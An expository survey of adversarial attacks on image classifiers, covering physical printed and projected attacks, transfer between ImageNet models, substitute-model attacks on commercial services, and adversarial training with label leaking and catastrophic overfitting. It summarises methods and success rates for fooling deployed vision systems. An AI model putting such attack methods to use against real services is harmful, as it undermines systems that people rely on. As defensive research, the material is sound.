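Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried to avoid that drawback by measuring the distortion instead of simulating it. They repeated the print-and-photograph test on a ResNet-50 with six ImageNet images, a colour laser printer and an iPhone 13 Pro. At each step of the attack they printed the current images, photographed the sheet and computed the loss on the cropped photographs.

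It is impossible to backpropagate through a printer, so they took the gradient with respect to the photograph and applied it to the digital file as though the two were the same image. This approximation is crude, but brightening a pixel in the file generally brightens the matching pixel in the photograph. The sign of the gradient should therefore usually be right, and FGSM and PGD use only the sign. The table shows how many of the six photographed images the model still classified correctly. Without an attack, it classified five correctly.

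| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, computed digitally | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| FGSM, printer and camera included | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| PGD, computed digitally | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| PGD, printer and camera included | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The digitally computed PGD attack fooled the model on all six image files at every budget, but the model classified two or three of the images correctly once they were printed and photographed. When the attack computation included the printer and camera, ε = 4 was enough to fool the model on every photograph. The model still classified three of these six digital files correctly, because the perturbations were adapted to the equipment.

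Six images are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. The attacker also had to print and photograph a new sheet for each of the twelve PGD steps, and the test used the same printer and phone as the attack, so another phone might give a different result. Even so, the experiment is good evidence that the high destruction rates of 2016 were largely due to attacks designed without accounting for the camera, and that a small perturbation budget can be enough to fool a classifier with a printed image.

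*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) likewise argues for computing attacks on physical images. In its comparison of three digital patches with their printed versions, 99.34% of pixels differed on average. This does not necessarily mean the patches looked very different, because the figure counts even the smallest change to a pixel.

### Physical tests in 2025 and 2026

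Recent tests again show that an attack's success on digital images does not reliably predict its success on printed ones. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) attacks a classifier by drawing thin coloured bars over 1–2% of the image, guided only by the model's output probabilities. On a ResNet-50, the attack succeeded on 99% of digital images but only 46% of photographs of printed images taken with a Pixel 7 phone. IMPACT, an earlier attack that uses irregular patches, fell from 85% to 52%, so it did better than STROKE on the printed images. Gupta and colleagues call the test preliminary. They kept the phone at 20 cm with no tilt, so they did not test the effect of viewpoint.

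The largest print test used much simpler images. Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, printed and scanned 144,000 adversarial pictures of ballot bubbles, which four classifiers had to label as filled or blank. A max-norm attack with ε = 16 reduced two convolutional networks to 0% accuracy digitally, but both classified every printed version correctly. After printing and scanning, the most damaging attack for three of the four models was one that limits the sum of all the changes and can therefore concentrate them on a few pixels. Before classification, the scans passed through a network trained to remove printing noise, which probably removed some of the perturbations too. The pictures measured only 40 × 50 pixels, so the percentages are weak evidence about ImageNet models.

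Other attackers change the object or its lighting. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, printed adversarial stickers for five kinds of object. The stickers fooled the classifier in 70% of cases on average across varying viewpoints, with five pictures per object. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, projected a faint pattern of light onto the object instead. They photographed each scene from 18 positions to build a simulation of how the scene reflects projected light, then optimised a single pattern against three classifiers over all 18 views. Their method is close to EOT, with the viewpoints taken from measurements of the real scene.

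The projected patterns were tested on five scenes from 20 new viewpoints each, using Inception v3 and two newer ImageNet models, ViT and ConvNeXt v2. The classifiers gave a wrong label in 74.9% of cases, compared with 56.9% for the earlier projector attack from *CAPAA* (2025), which models a single view. The 74.9% includes any mistakes the classifiers would have made from an awkward angle without the projection. Targeted attacks succeeded in 32.0% of cases, a figure that chance errors can hardly inflate.

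In a test on three new scenes, Han and colleagues optimised for all 18 views instead of one, which raised untargeted success from 50.7% to 90.9% and targeted success from 10.2% to 51.5%. The 18-view method did much better on these scenes than on the first five, so the rates depend heavily on the scene. The attack needs a stationary object and 45 minutes to an hour of computation per scene, and it works poorly on dark surfaces, which reflect too little of the projected light. No method the team tried could make the classifiers label a teddy bear as sunscreen.

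## How often perturbations transfer between ImageNet models, and why

A black-box attacker can compute a perturbation on a different model and hope it transfers. Two studies from 2016 measured how often this works on ImageNet. Their results look very different, mostly because they counted successes differently and one allowed larger perturbations.

### Transfer rate and error rate

In "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", Kurakin and colleagues reported two figures for each pair of models, using 1,000 random test images. The transfer rate is the share of altered images that the attacked model misclassifies, counting only those that the source model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. It suits an attacker who tries every image on their own model first and discards the failures. The error rate is the share of all 1,000 altered images that the attacked model misclassifies,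 including images that never fooled the source model and images that the attacked model would have got wrong anyway.

The table gives both figures at ε = 16 for two Inception v3 models that differ only in their random initial parameters and the order of their training images. Without an attack, such a model has a top-1 error rate of about 22% and a top-5 error rate of about 6%.

| Attack | Source model's error | Transfer rate | Attacked model's error | Transfer rate, top-5 | Attacked model's error, top-5 |
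|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 56% | 52% | 50% | 28% |
| Basic iterative | 78% | 46% | 51% | 15% | 17% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 100% | 13% | 32% | 8% | 12% |

About 22 points of the attacked model's 32% error under the least-likely-class method are ordinary mistakes. The 32% error is consistent with the 13% transfer rate. Of 1,000 images, the source model gets about 220 wrong without the attack, and the attack fools it on nearly all of the other 780. If both models make their ordinary mistakes on the same images, a 13% transfer rate adds about 100 mistakes to the attacked model's 220. Their ordinary mistakes probably don't overlap entirely, so the 13% probably includes some images that the attacked model would have got wrong without the attack. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) avoids this problem by counting only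 images that both models classify correctly before the attack.

Kurakin and colleagues found the same ranking when they added an Inception v3 with a different activation function and the newer Inception v4. Across all pairs, transfer rates were 47–59% for FGSM, 30–46% for the basic iterative method and 9–15% for the least-likely-class method. They concluded that one-step attacks are the best choice for a black-box attacker, and that the poor transfer of multi-step attacks gives models some indirect protection against them. They tentatively suggested that multi-step attacks transfer poorly because they overfit to the source model's parameters. The methods ranked in the same order in their camera experiment, where FGSM's crude pattern survived best.

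The evidence that multi-step attacks transfer worse than FGSM is uneven. In top-1 error, FGSM and the basic iterative method are practically tied, because the iterative method fools the source model more often and so has more examples that could transfer. FGSM is clearly ahead only in top-5 error. The method that transfers worst also targets a very distant class, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of taking many steps. Later multi-step attacks that add momentum or vary the input transfer better than FGSM, so the conclusion doesn't hold for multi-step attacks in general.

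Every attack transferred better with a larger budget. Raising ε from 8 to 16 added less than 1% to the number of images that fooled the source model, but over 20% to the number that also fooled the attacked model. The extra budget is therefore much more useful to a black-box attacker than to a white-box one.

### Larger perturbations and chosen classes

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested 100 images on three ResNets, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They used only images that all five models classified correctly, so that ordinary errors would not count as transfer. Their main attack ran the Adam optimiser for 100 steps to lower the probability of the true class. It set no explicit limit on the perturbation, whose size depended on the step size.

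They measured that size as the root mean square, the square root of the average squared change per pixel value, and it was about 23 on the 0–255 scale. A perturbation within Kurakin's limit of 16 has a root mean square of at most 16, so the two studies' success rates are not comparable.

At this size, untargeted examples transferred readily. The source model misclassified every image, and the other networks misclassified 61–95% of them, depending on the pair. A one-step attack along the gradient, without taking its sign, transferred about as well, at 75–93%. Random noise of the same size caused errors on only 14–33% of images, so most of the effect came from the direction of the perturbation. When Liu and colleagues reduced the step size, the perturbations shrank to a root mean square of 1.2–1.6. The source model still misclassified every image, but other networks misclassified at most 16%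 of them.

Targeted examples almost never transferred. For each image, Liu and colleagues chose a target class far in meaning from the true one. The source model always predicted the target class, but no other network did for more than 4% of the images. Enlarging the perturbations to about 31 raised this maximum only to 5%.

### Attacking several source models together

To make targeted examples transfer, Liu and colleagues computed each perturbation on several source models at once. For *k* models, they minimised

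−log(α₁p₁(y_t | X′) + … + α_k p_k(y_t | X′)) + λd(X′, X).

Here pᵢ(y_t | X′) is the probability that model i assigns to the target class, the weights αᵢ sum to 1, and d measures the size of the perturbation. In practice they weighted the models equally and set λ to 0. At each step they computed a separate Adam update for each model and summed the updates. They hoped that a perturbation that fools several networks would depend less on the peculiarities of any one.

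Each attack was computed on four of the five networks and tested on the fifth, with each network left out in turn. The table gives the share of images for which the attack succeeded. The perturbations had a root mean square of about 30 in the two targeted columns and about 17 in the last column.

| Attacked model | Target class, one source model | Target class, four source models | Any wrong class, four source models |
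|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1–5% | 38% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | 1–2% | 43% | 99% |
| ResNet-50 | 0–2% | 46% | 98% |
| VGG-16 | 1–2% | 24% | 94% |
| GoogLeNet | 0–1% | 11% | 95% |

The perturbations were nearly the same size with one source model as with four, so their size can't explain the targeted improvement. The ResNets may have been easier to attack because two of the four source models were always ResNets too. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no closely similar model among their sources, so the 11% for GoogLeNet is probably nearer to what an attacker could expect against an unfamiliar design.

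One-step attacks, whether they used one source model or four, produced the target class for at most 2% of images, even on the source models themselves. A one-step attack can only move an image along a single line, and few classes lie on that line. Liu and colleagues mapped each network's predictions for one photograph of an anemone fish on a plane that contained VGG-16's gradient direction. No network predicted more than 21 of the 1,000 classes across the plane. Kurakin's advice to use one-step attacks against an unknown model therefore applies only when the attacker will accept any wrong class.

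Liu and colleagues also tried their images on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They knew nothing about its model or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Of the targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone, 57% received labels unrelated to the true class and 2% received labels close to the target. For images computed on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. One picture of a dogsled, altered so that the source models would classify it as a rose hip, received the labels "cherry", "branch" and "fruit".

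This was good early evidence that a commercial service was vulnerable to attackers who built their attack without querying it. The gain from using four source models is harder to judge because the images made with them also had larger perturbations, about 31 compared with 24, and the researchers decided for themselves which labels were close enough to count.

### Substitute models and universal perturbations

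Liu and colleagues downloaded pretrained source models. An attacker who has neither a suitable model nor the data to train one can train a substitute on labels from the attacked model. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues used the attacked model to label a few images and trained a substitute network on them. They then shifted each image in the direction that most affected the substitute's score for its label, labelled the new images with the attacked model and trained the substitute again. Each round doubled the training set and concentrated the new images where the substitute's output changed fastest.

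In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute model starting from 150 handwritten digits. After six rounds its accuracy was only 81%, but 84.24% of the adversarial examples computed on it fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind. When they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, 78.72% of the examples fooled it. A substitute evidently doesn't need to be an accurate copy. Similar attacks on models hosted by Amazon and Google succeeded for 96.19% and 88.94% of examples. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that deep networks and logistic regression could serve as substitutes for every kind of model it studied except decision trees. The first paper used digits and traffic signs, however, so its results give no success rate for ImageNet.

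Universal perturbations also reduce the attacker's work, because a single pattern fools a model on most images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such patterns from 10,000 ImageNet training images. Their algorithm goes through the images one by one. Whenever the current pattern fails to change the prediction for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that would, adds it to the pattern and brings the result back within the budget.

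With a budget of 10, the patterns changed 78–94% of predictions on the networks they were computed on and 39–74% on other networks, measured on validation images that the algorithm had not used. A pattern computed on VGG-19 changed more than half of the predictions of each of the five other networks. These rates slightly overstate the attack's success, since they also count changes from one wrong label to another. Even so, a fixed pattern transferred roughly as well as Kurakin's FGSM perturbations, which had a larger budget and needed a new gradient for every image.

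### Gradients and decision boundaries

Goodfellow and colleagues had expected perturbations to transfer between images, and they explained transfer between models in much the same way. If a model is roughly linear, a perturbation can fool it by pointing only partly in the direction of the gradient, provided the perturbation is large enough. They suggested that networks trained on the same task resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, and therefore share its weaknesses. Goodfellow later illustrated this with two logistic regression models, which learned similar weights from different sets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

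To test the idea, Goodfellow and colleagues generated adversarial examples on a deep MNIST network and gave them to two shallow models. When the deep network and a shallow linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a radial basis function network, a nonlinear model that responds strongly only near particular points, were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. This supports the linear account, although Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that the account did not explain every shared mistake.

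Liu and colleagues concluded that the account fails on ImageNet, because the gradients of their five networks were nearly at right angles. The average cosine similarity between two networks' gradients for the same image was only 0.01 to 0.04. That rules out close alignment, but weak alignment may be enough for perturbations to transfer, and the gradients agree far more than chance would predict. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in magnitude, and it is as likely to be negative as positive.

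If the loss were linear and the cosine between the two models' gradients were 0.02, a perturbation along the source model's gradient would have to be 50 times as large as one along the attacked model's own gradient to have the same effect. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 with a root mean square change of about 0.5. Fifty times that is about 25, close to the size at which Liu's examples transferred. This comparison is rough, because it mixes different models and attacks and the loss is not linear over such distances. Still, it suggests that nearly perpendicular gradients are compatible with large perturbations transferring often and small ones rarely.

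Liu and colleagues explained transfer by the position of the decision boundaries, where a model's prediction changes from one class to another. On the plane they mapped for the anemone fish, the five networks classified the image correctly in regions with closely matching outlines. All five boundaries were nearer in VGG-16's gradient direction than in a random direction. Only VGG-16 had a small hole of wrong predictions inside its correct region, and a small perturbation that ends in such a hole fools VGG-16 alone. The plot covers one image and one plane, so it illustrates the explanation but does not show how generally it holds.

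When two networks both misclassified an example computed on VGG-16, they also gave it the same wrong label 13–40% of the time, even though 999 wrong labels were possible. Some of this agreement probably comes from classes that resemble noisy texture, such as "jigsaw puzzle", which alone accounted for 7–15% of each network's predictions.

### How many directions models share

In "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples", Tramèr and colleagues measured the overlap between models more systematically, though on MNIST and a malware dataset rather than ImageNet. For each image, they looked for the largest set of mutually perpendicular directions that each raised the loss enough to fool the source model. The squared cosines between a fixed gradient and any such set add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² directions can have a cosine of α or more. A model fooled only by perturbations closely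 aligned with its gradient therefore has few such directions, while one fooled at a cosine of 0.15 can have up to 44.

For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 directions fooled the source model, and 25 of these also fooled the attacked model. Random mixtures of these 25 directions fooled the attacked model 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, which are closer in design to ImageNet classifiers, the averages were 15 and 2. The large space of shared directions was therefore found for only one pair of simple networks, and it is unclear how far this result extends to ImageNet.

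The same study measured the distance between different models' boundaries. For two undefended networks, the average gap in the adversarial direction was 0.32 in L2 distance, and the source model's boundary was 1.64 from the image. A perturbation of length 2 would therefore usually cross both boundaries, and the attack used a length of 5. This fits Liu's result that small perturbations cross the source model's boundary but often don't reach the other model's.

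Perturbations made without a source model can also fool classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of handwritten 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3. This reduced a linear model's accuracy from 98.2% to 39% and a deep network's from 99.3% to 43%, although a convolutional network still classified 76% correctly. They also proved that, under certain conditions on the data and the model, such a shift must cause the model to misclassify some images.

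They then built a case in which transfer fails. They changed two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. The product of the two values identifies the digit perfectly, and a quadratic model can compute that product but a linear model cannot. On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between these two kinds of model. On the altered digits, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. The usual kind worked on the linear model, and flipping the sign of one central pixel worked on the quadratic model. The dataset is artificial, but it shows that two accurate, vulnerable models need not share adversarial examples, because transfer depends on whether they have learned to use the same patterns.

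### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the shared patterns are real properties of the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst allowed perturbation:

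E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

Ordinary training leads a network to use features that improve accuracy, even if they are not robust. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features will fool both.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether fragile features carry real information. They perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabelled the image with that class, so every label in the new training set looked wrong to a person. In one version, they gave all images of a class the same new label, for example labelling every dog a cat. A network that learned from the visible objects in that set would do badly on ordinary photographs, because it would call dogs cats.

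Networks trained on this set still correctly classified 64.4% of unaltered test images on Restricted ImageNet, which groups ImageNet classes into a few broad categories, and 43.7% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was higher when the new labels were chosen at random (87.9% and 63.3%), but a little of the visible information may have helped in that version. The consistent relabelling is therefore the stronger evidence that the perturbations themselves contained patterns useful for classifying real photographs.

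Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on relabelled images whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples transferred most often to the architectures that learned most from these images. The theory predicts this, although five architectures are a small sample. The theory doesn't cover every adversarial example, however. Preetum Nakkiran deliberately constructed perturbations that do not transfer, and a network cannot learn to classify real images from them. These perturbations seem to exploit peculiarities of a single model, like the hole in VGG-16's correct region.

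Fragile features may have more in common with robust ones than this experiment suggests. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that both rely on the same underlying patterns, and uses this connection to produce targeted examples that transfer well.

### Whether robust models are more alike

Ordinary networks may differ partly in which fragile features they use. Adversarial training discourages such features, so it might make networks more alike. Jones and colleagues reported in 2022 that robust ImageNet models form very similar internal representations, whatever their architecture. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) tested this claim with four similarity measures and three datasets.

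On the full ImageNet, representations in the layer before the final classifier became more similar as robustness increased. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only one of the four similarity measures showed a significant trend. The models' predictions for ordinary images agreed less often as robustness increased. Much of this disagreement came from the final layer. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced it with a newly trained one, the robust models agreed more than before, and mostly more than standard models did.

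They also altered images until a model's internal representation of them matched that of a different picture. This process adds mainly the features that the model uses. More robust models agreed more closely on these images, on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which fits the idea that robust models rely on more similar features. However, the experiments compared representations and predictions and did not measure how often attacks transfer, so they are only indirect evidence that shared features explain transfer.

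## Adversarial training on one-step perturbations

Adversarial training teaches a model to give adversarially altered images their original labels. The model changes at every training step, so the algorithm keeps computing new altered images from the current parameters. Goodfellow and colleagues did this on MNIST with FGSM in 2014. Kurakin and colleagues extended the method to ImageNet in "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale", training an Inception v3 on one-step perturbations. The resulting model lost little accuracy under one-step attacks but nearly all of it under the strongest multi-step attack.

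### The training procedure

Every training step has four parts:

1. Read a batch of m = 32 training images.
2. Alter k = 16 of them with the one-step least-likely-class attack, computed on the network as it currently stands.
3. Replace those 16 originals with their altered versions and leave the other 16 images clean.
4. Compute the loss on the new batch and update the network's parameters.

The loss weights the clean and adversarial images differently:

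Loss = [Σ_clean J(Xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σ_adv J(Xᵢ_adv, yᵢ)] / [(m − k) + λk].

Kurakin and colleagues set λ to 0.3. The denominator is then 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8, so the clean images carry 77% of the weight and the adversarial ones 23%.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues had replaced the whole batch with adversarial examples. Kurakin's group found that this wasn't worthwhile on ImageNet. With 4 adversarial images in each batch of 32, the model reached 78.3% clean accuracy and 65.8% under the one-step attack at ε = 16. With 16 adversarial images, the figures were 77.6% and 75.4%. Replacing all 32 lowered clean accuracy by a further 1.3 points, to 76.3%, and raised accuracy under attack by only 0.4 points, to 75.8%.

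The clean and adversarial images share a batch because of batch normalisation. This operation subtracts the batch mean from each filter's outputs and divides the result by the batch standard deviation. A model in use may receive only one image at a time, so it uses running averages of the mean and variance collected during training. Kurakin and colleagues report that mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch was important, but don't say why. Presumably, if all-clean batches alternated with all-adversarial ones, the network would learn with two different sets of statistics and then have to use an average that fitted neither.

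Networks trained with a single perturbation budget ε became robust only to that value, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for every adversarial example. They took the absolute value of a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, cut off at 16. The average ε was about 5.8, so most training perturbations were far smaller than the largest ones in the tests.

Tramèr and colleagues give the length of the full run, about 150,000 steps on 50 machines, as 187 passes through the training set. Attacking half of each batch (16 images) with a one-step method adds about 50% to the computation needed for training. A 20-step attack on the same images would make each training step take about eleven times as much computation as an ordinary one.

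Training used only clean images for the first 10,000 steps, which let many experiments start from the same partly trained model. Delaying adversarial training longer, up to 40,000 steps, lowered accuracy on strongly perturbed images by as much as 4 points.

### Results against one-step and multi-step attacks

Adversarial training reduced Inception v3's clean accuracy from 78.4% to 77.6%. The table gives the adversarially trained model's top-1 accuracy under attack. The last column gives the undefended model's accuracy at ε = 16.

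| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | Undefended, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely class | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% | 29.5% |
| Basic iterative | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% | 25.9% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

Adversarial training raised the model's accuracy against the one-step attack at ε = 16 by 44 points and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.8 points. It gave almost no improvement against the multi-step attacks, and the trained model did slightly worse than the undefended model against the basic iterative method at every ε.

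The one-step figures are suspicious because accuracy rose from 73.5% at ε = 2 to 74.5% at ε = 8. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a good attack should do at least as much damage with it. The rise suggests that the attack had stopped working properly on this model, and Tramèr and colleagues later traced much of the apparent robustness to gradient masking.

Kurakin and colleagues also tried an activation function whose output shrinks again for large inputs. Under the iterative least-likely-class attack, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 25.8% at ε = 4, but only from 1.6% to 2.4% at ε = 16. The change also lowered clean accuracy by about 2 points and accuracy under the one-step attack by 10 points.

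The small loss of clean accuracy was surprising because adversarial training had improved it on smaller datasets. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, limiting how closely a network can fit its training data. This helps a network that has memorised a small dataset, but networks of the time still misclassified many ImageNet training images, so a further limit could make them less accurate.

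That explanation is probably incomplete. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) kept separate normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images during training, then used only the clean statistics at test time. Training with adversarial examples in this way raised the clean accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large ImageNet classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%. The perturbations were small, with ε between 1 and 4, and the aim was accuracy rather than robustness. Still, the gain suggests that part of the usual loss of clean accuracy comes from normalising both kinds of image with the same statistics.

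### The failed attempt at multi-step training

Since the model failed against multi-step attacks, Kurakin and colleagues tried training on multi-step examples. They gained no robustness, could not prevent a significant loss of clean accuracy, and suspected that the task might need much larger models. A year later, Mądry and colleagues succeeded with multi-step training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and others eventually succeeded on ImageNet.

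The mixed batches may have been part of the problem. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained ResNet-152 models on ImageNet with multi-step attacks at ε = 16 and tested them with a targeted attack of 2,000 steps. With ten attack steps in training, a model trained on mixed batches had 3.2% accuracy under attack, while one trained on adversarial images alone had 36.8%. A third model, trained on both kinds of image but with separate normalisation for each, had 32.8%. The low accuracy with mixed batches therefore came mostly from sharing normalisation statistics, rather than from including clean images. Adversarial images produced larger means and variances inside the network than clean ones, so a single set of averages described neither kind well.

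With thirty attack steps in training, the mixed-batch model reached 20.9%, so a stronger training attack partly offsets the damage. Kurakin's multi-step attack used at most 20 steps, and far fewer for most of the perturbation budgets he trained on. His group's one-step experiments didn't reveal the problem, because removing all clean images changed accuracy at ε = 16 by only 0.4 points. Xie and Yuille used a different network and a different attack, so their result plausibly explains the 2016 failure but doesn't prove the cause.

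*Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out a practical drawback of separate statistics. Which set to apply to a new image depends on whether the image is adversarial, and nobody knows that in advance. Normalising each image on its own avoids the choice. Xie and Yuille's model with that design kept 39.0% accuracy under the 2,000-step attack, even though its training included clean images.

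### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues first noticed a problem when a model trained and tested with ordinary FGSM classified adversarial images more accurately than clean ones. It was correct on 76.6% of clean images, but on 87.0% of adversarial images at ε = 16 and 88.7% at ε = 8. At least a tenth of the test images therefore went from wrong to right when FGSM altered them.

Kurakin and colleagues described an effect they called label leaking, in which a model classifies an image correctly when the attack uses the true label but misclassifies it when the attack does not. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label by a simple, fixed rule, so a network that sees enough of these perturbations can learn to recognise which label produced them. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label. It also vanished with multi-step attacks, presumably because their perturbations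 are more varied and harder to recognise.

They then found leaking in the adversarially trained MNIST classifier from 2014 too. It had gone unnoticed because it affected at most 79 of the 10,000 test images, too few to raise accuracy under attack above clean accuracy.

He, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested the explanation directly on CIFAR-10. They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were true, and checked whether the network then predicted that label. With ten classes, guessing would match the random label 10% of the time, and a working attack should produce fewer matches because FGSM pushes the prediction away from the label it uses. A network trained on FGSM at ε = 16 predicted the random label for up to about 90% of images. At ε = 8, the highest figure was about 40%.

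In the network trained at ε = 8, removing a single filter from the first layer cut accuracy on FGSM images from 99.3% to 13.0% but barely changed clean accuracy. This is strong evidence that a network can infer the label from the perturbation, at least on small images.

In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such perturbations contain a pattern common to all images of a class. They compare it to a backdoor trigger, a mark that an attacker plants in training data so that the model responds to the mark instead of the picture. However, the perturbations they measured for different classes overlapped almost completely, so the pattern shared within a class can only be a small part of each perturbation.

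#### A rival account

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, objected that label leaking also occurs in networks that never trained on FGSM. They trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 using Kurakin's recipe with the least-likely-class attack. The network classified 95.2% of FGSM images correctly at ε = 16, compared with 92.3% of clean images. They concluded that leaking is a natural result of adversarial training and can occur even when the training attack doesn't use true labels.

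FGSM uses only the gradient at the clean image. Na and colleagues explain that if the gradient at some point along the attack's path is negatively correlated with the gradient at the clean image, moving further in the original direction lowers the loss, and the model becomes more accurate as ε grows. On a 20-layer network trained with Kurakin's recipe, they measured a slightly negative average correlation for ε between about 1 and 3.

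*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a similar effect, in which some one-step examples computed on one-step-trained networks lower the loss they are supposed to raise.

The two accounts seem to explain different parts of the effect. Under the least-likely-class attack, Na's 110-layer network also became more accurate as the budget grew, from 88.3% at ε = 2 to 90.7% at ε = 16, much as Kurakin's ImageNet model did between ε = 2 and ε = 8. Changing gradients could produce such a rise without any leaked label. But accuracy exceeded the clean level only under FGSM, the attack that used the true label at test time. The negative correlation was also weak and confined to small budgets, so it doesn't obviously account for the 95.2% accuracy at ε = 16. Kurakin's explanation better accounts for accuracy above the clean level, but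 it needs correcting, because a network can pick up the label at test time without having trained on FGSM.

#### The remedy

Kurakin and colleagues advised against using the true label to compute one-step attacks. They suggested using the model's predicted class instead for testing, and targeting the least likely class or a random one for training. After 90,000 training steps, either target gave about 76% clean accuracy and 72% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 16, compared with 37% for an undefended model. Training on random noise didn't help.

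Training on FGSM with the predicted class raised accuracy to only 40%. This is odd, because the attack is identical to ordinary FGSM whenever the model's prediction is right, and training on ordinary FGSM gave 83%. Perhaps most of that 83% came from label leaking. The result is also hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that training on any one-step attack gives robustness to all of them.

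*Gray-box Adversarial Training* (2018) rejects the remedy, arguing that training needs strong attacks and that FGSM does more damage than the least-likely-class and random-class versions. But FGSM and the least-likely-class attack did similar damage to Kurakin's undefended Inception v3. Damage to a finished model is also a poor guide to what happens in training, where the network can adapt to the attack. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM at large budgets overfitted to its narrow range of perturbations, did poorly on clean images and had no robustness to PGD.

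#### Sudden collapse during training

*Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that one-step training with FGSM can produce real robustness, but tends to fail if the attack starts from the unaltered image or takes too large a step. In the failed runs, accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. He's networks had collapsed in this way before the random-label test.

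Catastrophic overfitting remains a problem in 2026. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM, and its accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. Clean accuracy rose during the collapse and the network still resisted FGSM, so the usual training metrics did not reveal the failure.

Pan's fix keeps a running average of the network's parameters and resets the network to that average whenever accuracy under PGD drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented collapse in every run on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The method trains on one-step examples but needs regular multi-step tests to detect collapse. Pan did not try it on the full ImageNet.

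### Larger models

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether bigger networks gain more from adversarial training, first by adding two Inception blocks. Adversarial training lowered the deeper model's clean accuracy by 0.6 points, compared with 0.8 for the standard model. Under the one-step attack, the deeper model's accuracy was 75.4% at ε = 2 and 74.4% at ε = 16, compared with 73.5% and 73.9% for the standard model.

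The advantage at ε = 16 is too small to mean much. In other experiments in the same paper, standard-sized models trained with apparently the same recipe reached 74.5% and 75.4%. The deeper model beat all the standard-sized models only at ε = 2 and ε = 4.

In a second experiment, Kurakin and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and multiplied the number of filters in every convolution by a factor between 0.5 and 2. At each size, they trained one model with adversarial training and one without. Larger models are more accurate on clean images, so the researchers compared sizes by the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy.

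Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate model size. With adversarial training, it kept rising as the models grew, and approached 1 for one-step attacks at twice the usual number of filters. It generally rose for multi-step attacks too, but stayed far below 1. Much of this evidence comes from the one-step attack that gave misleading results elsewhere in the study, so it only weakly supports the idea that larger models are actually more robust.

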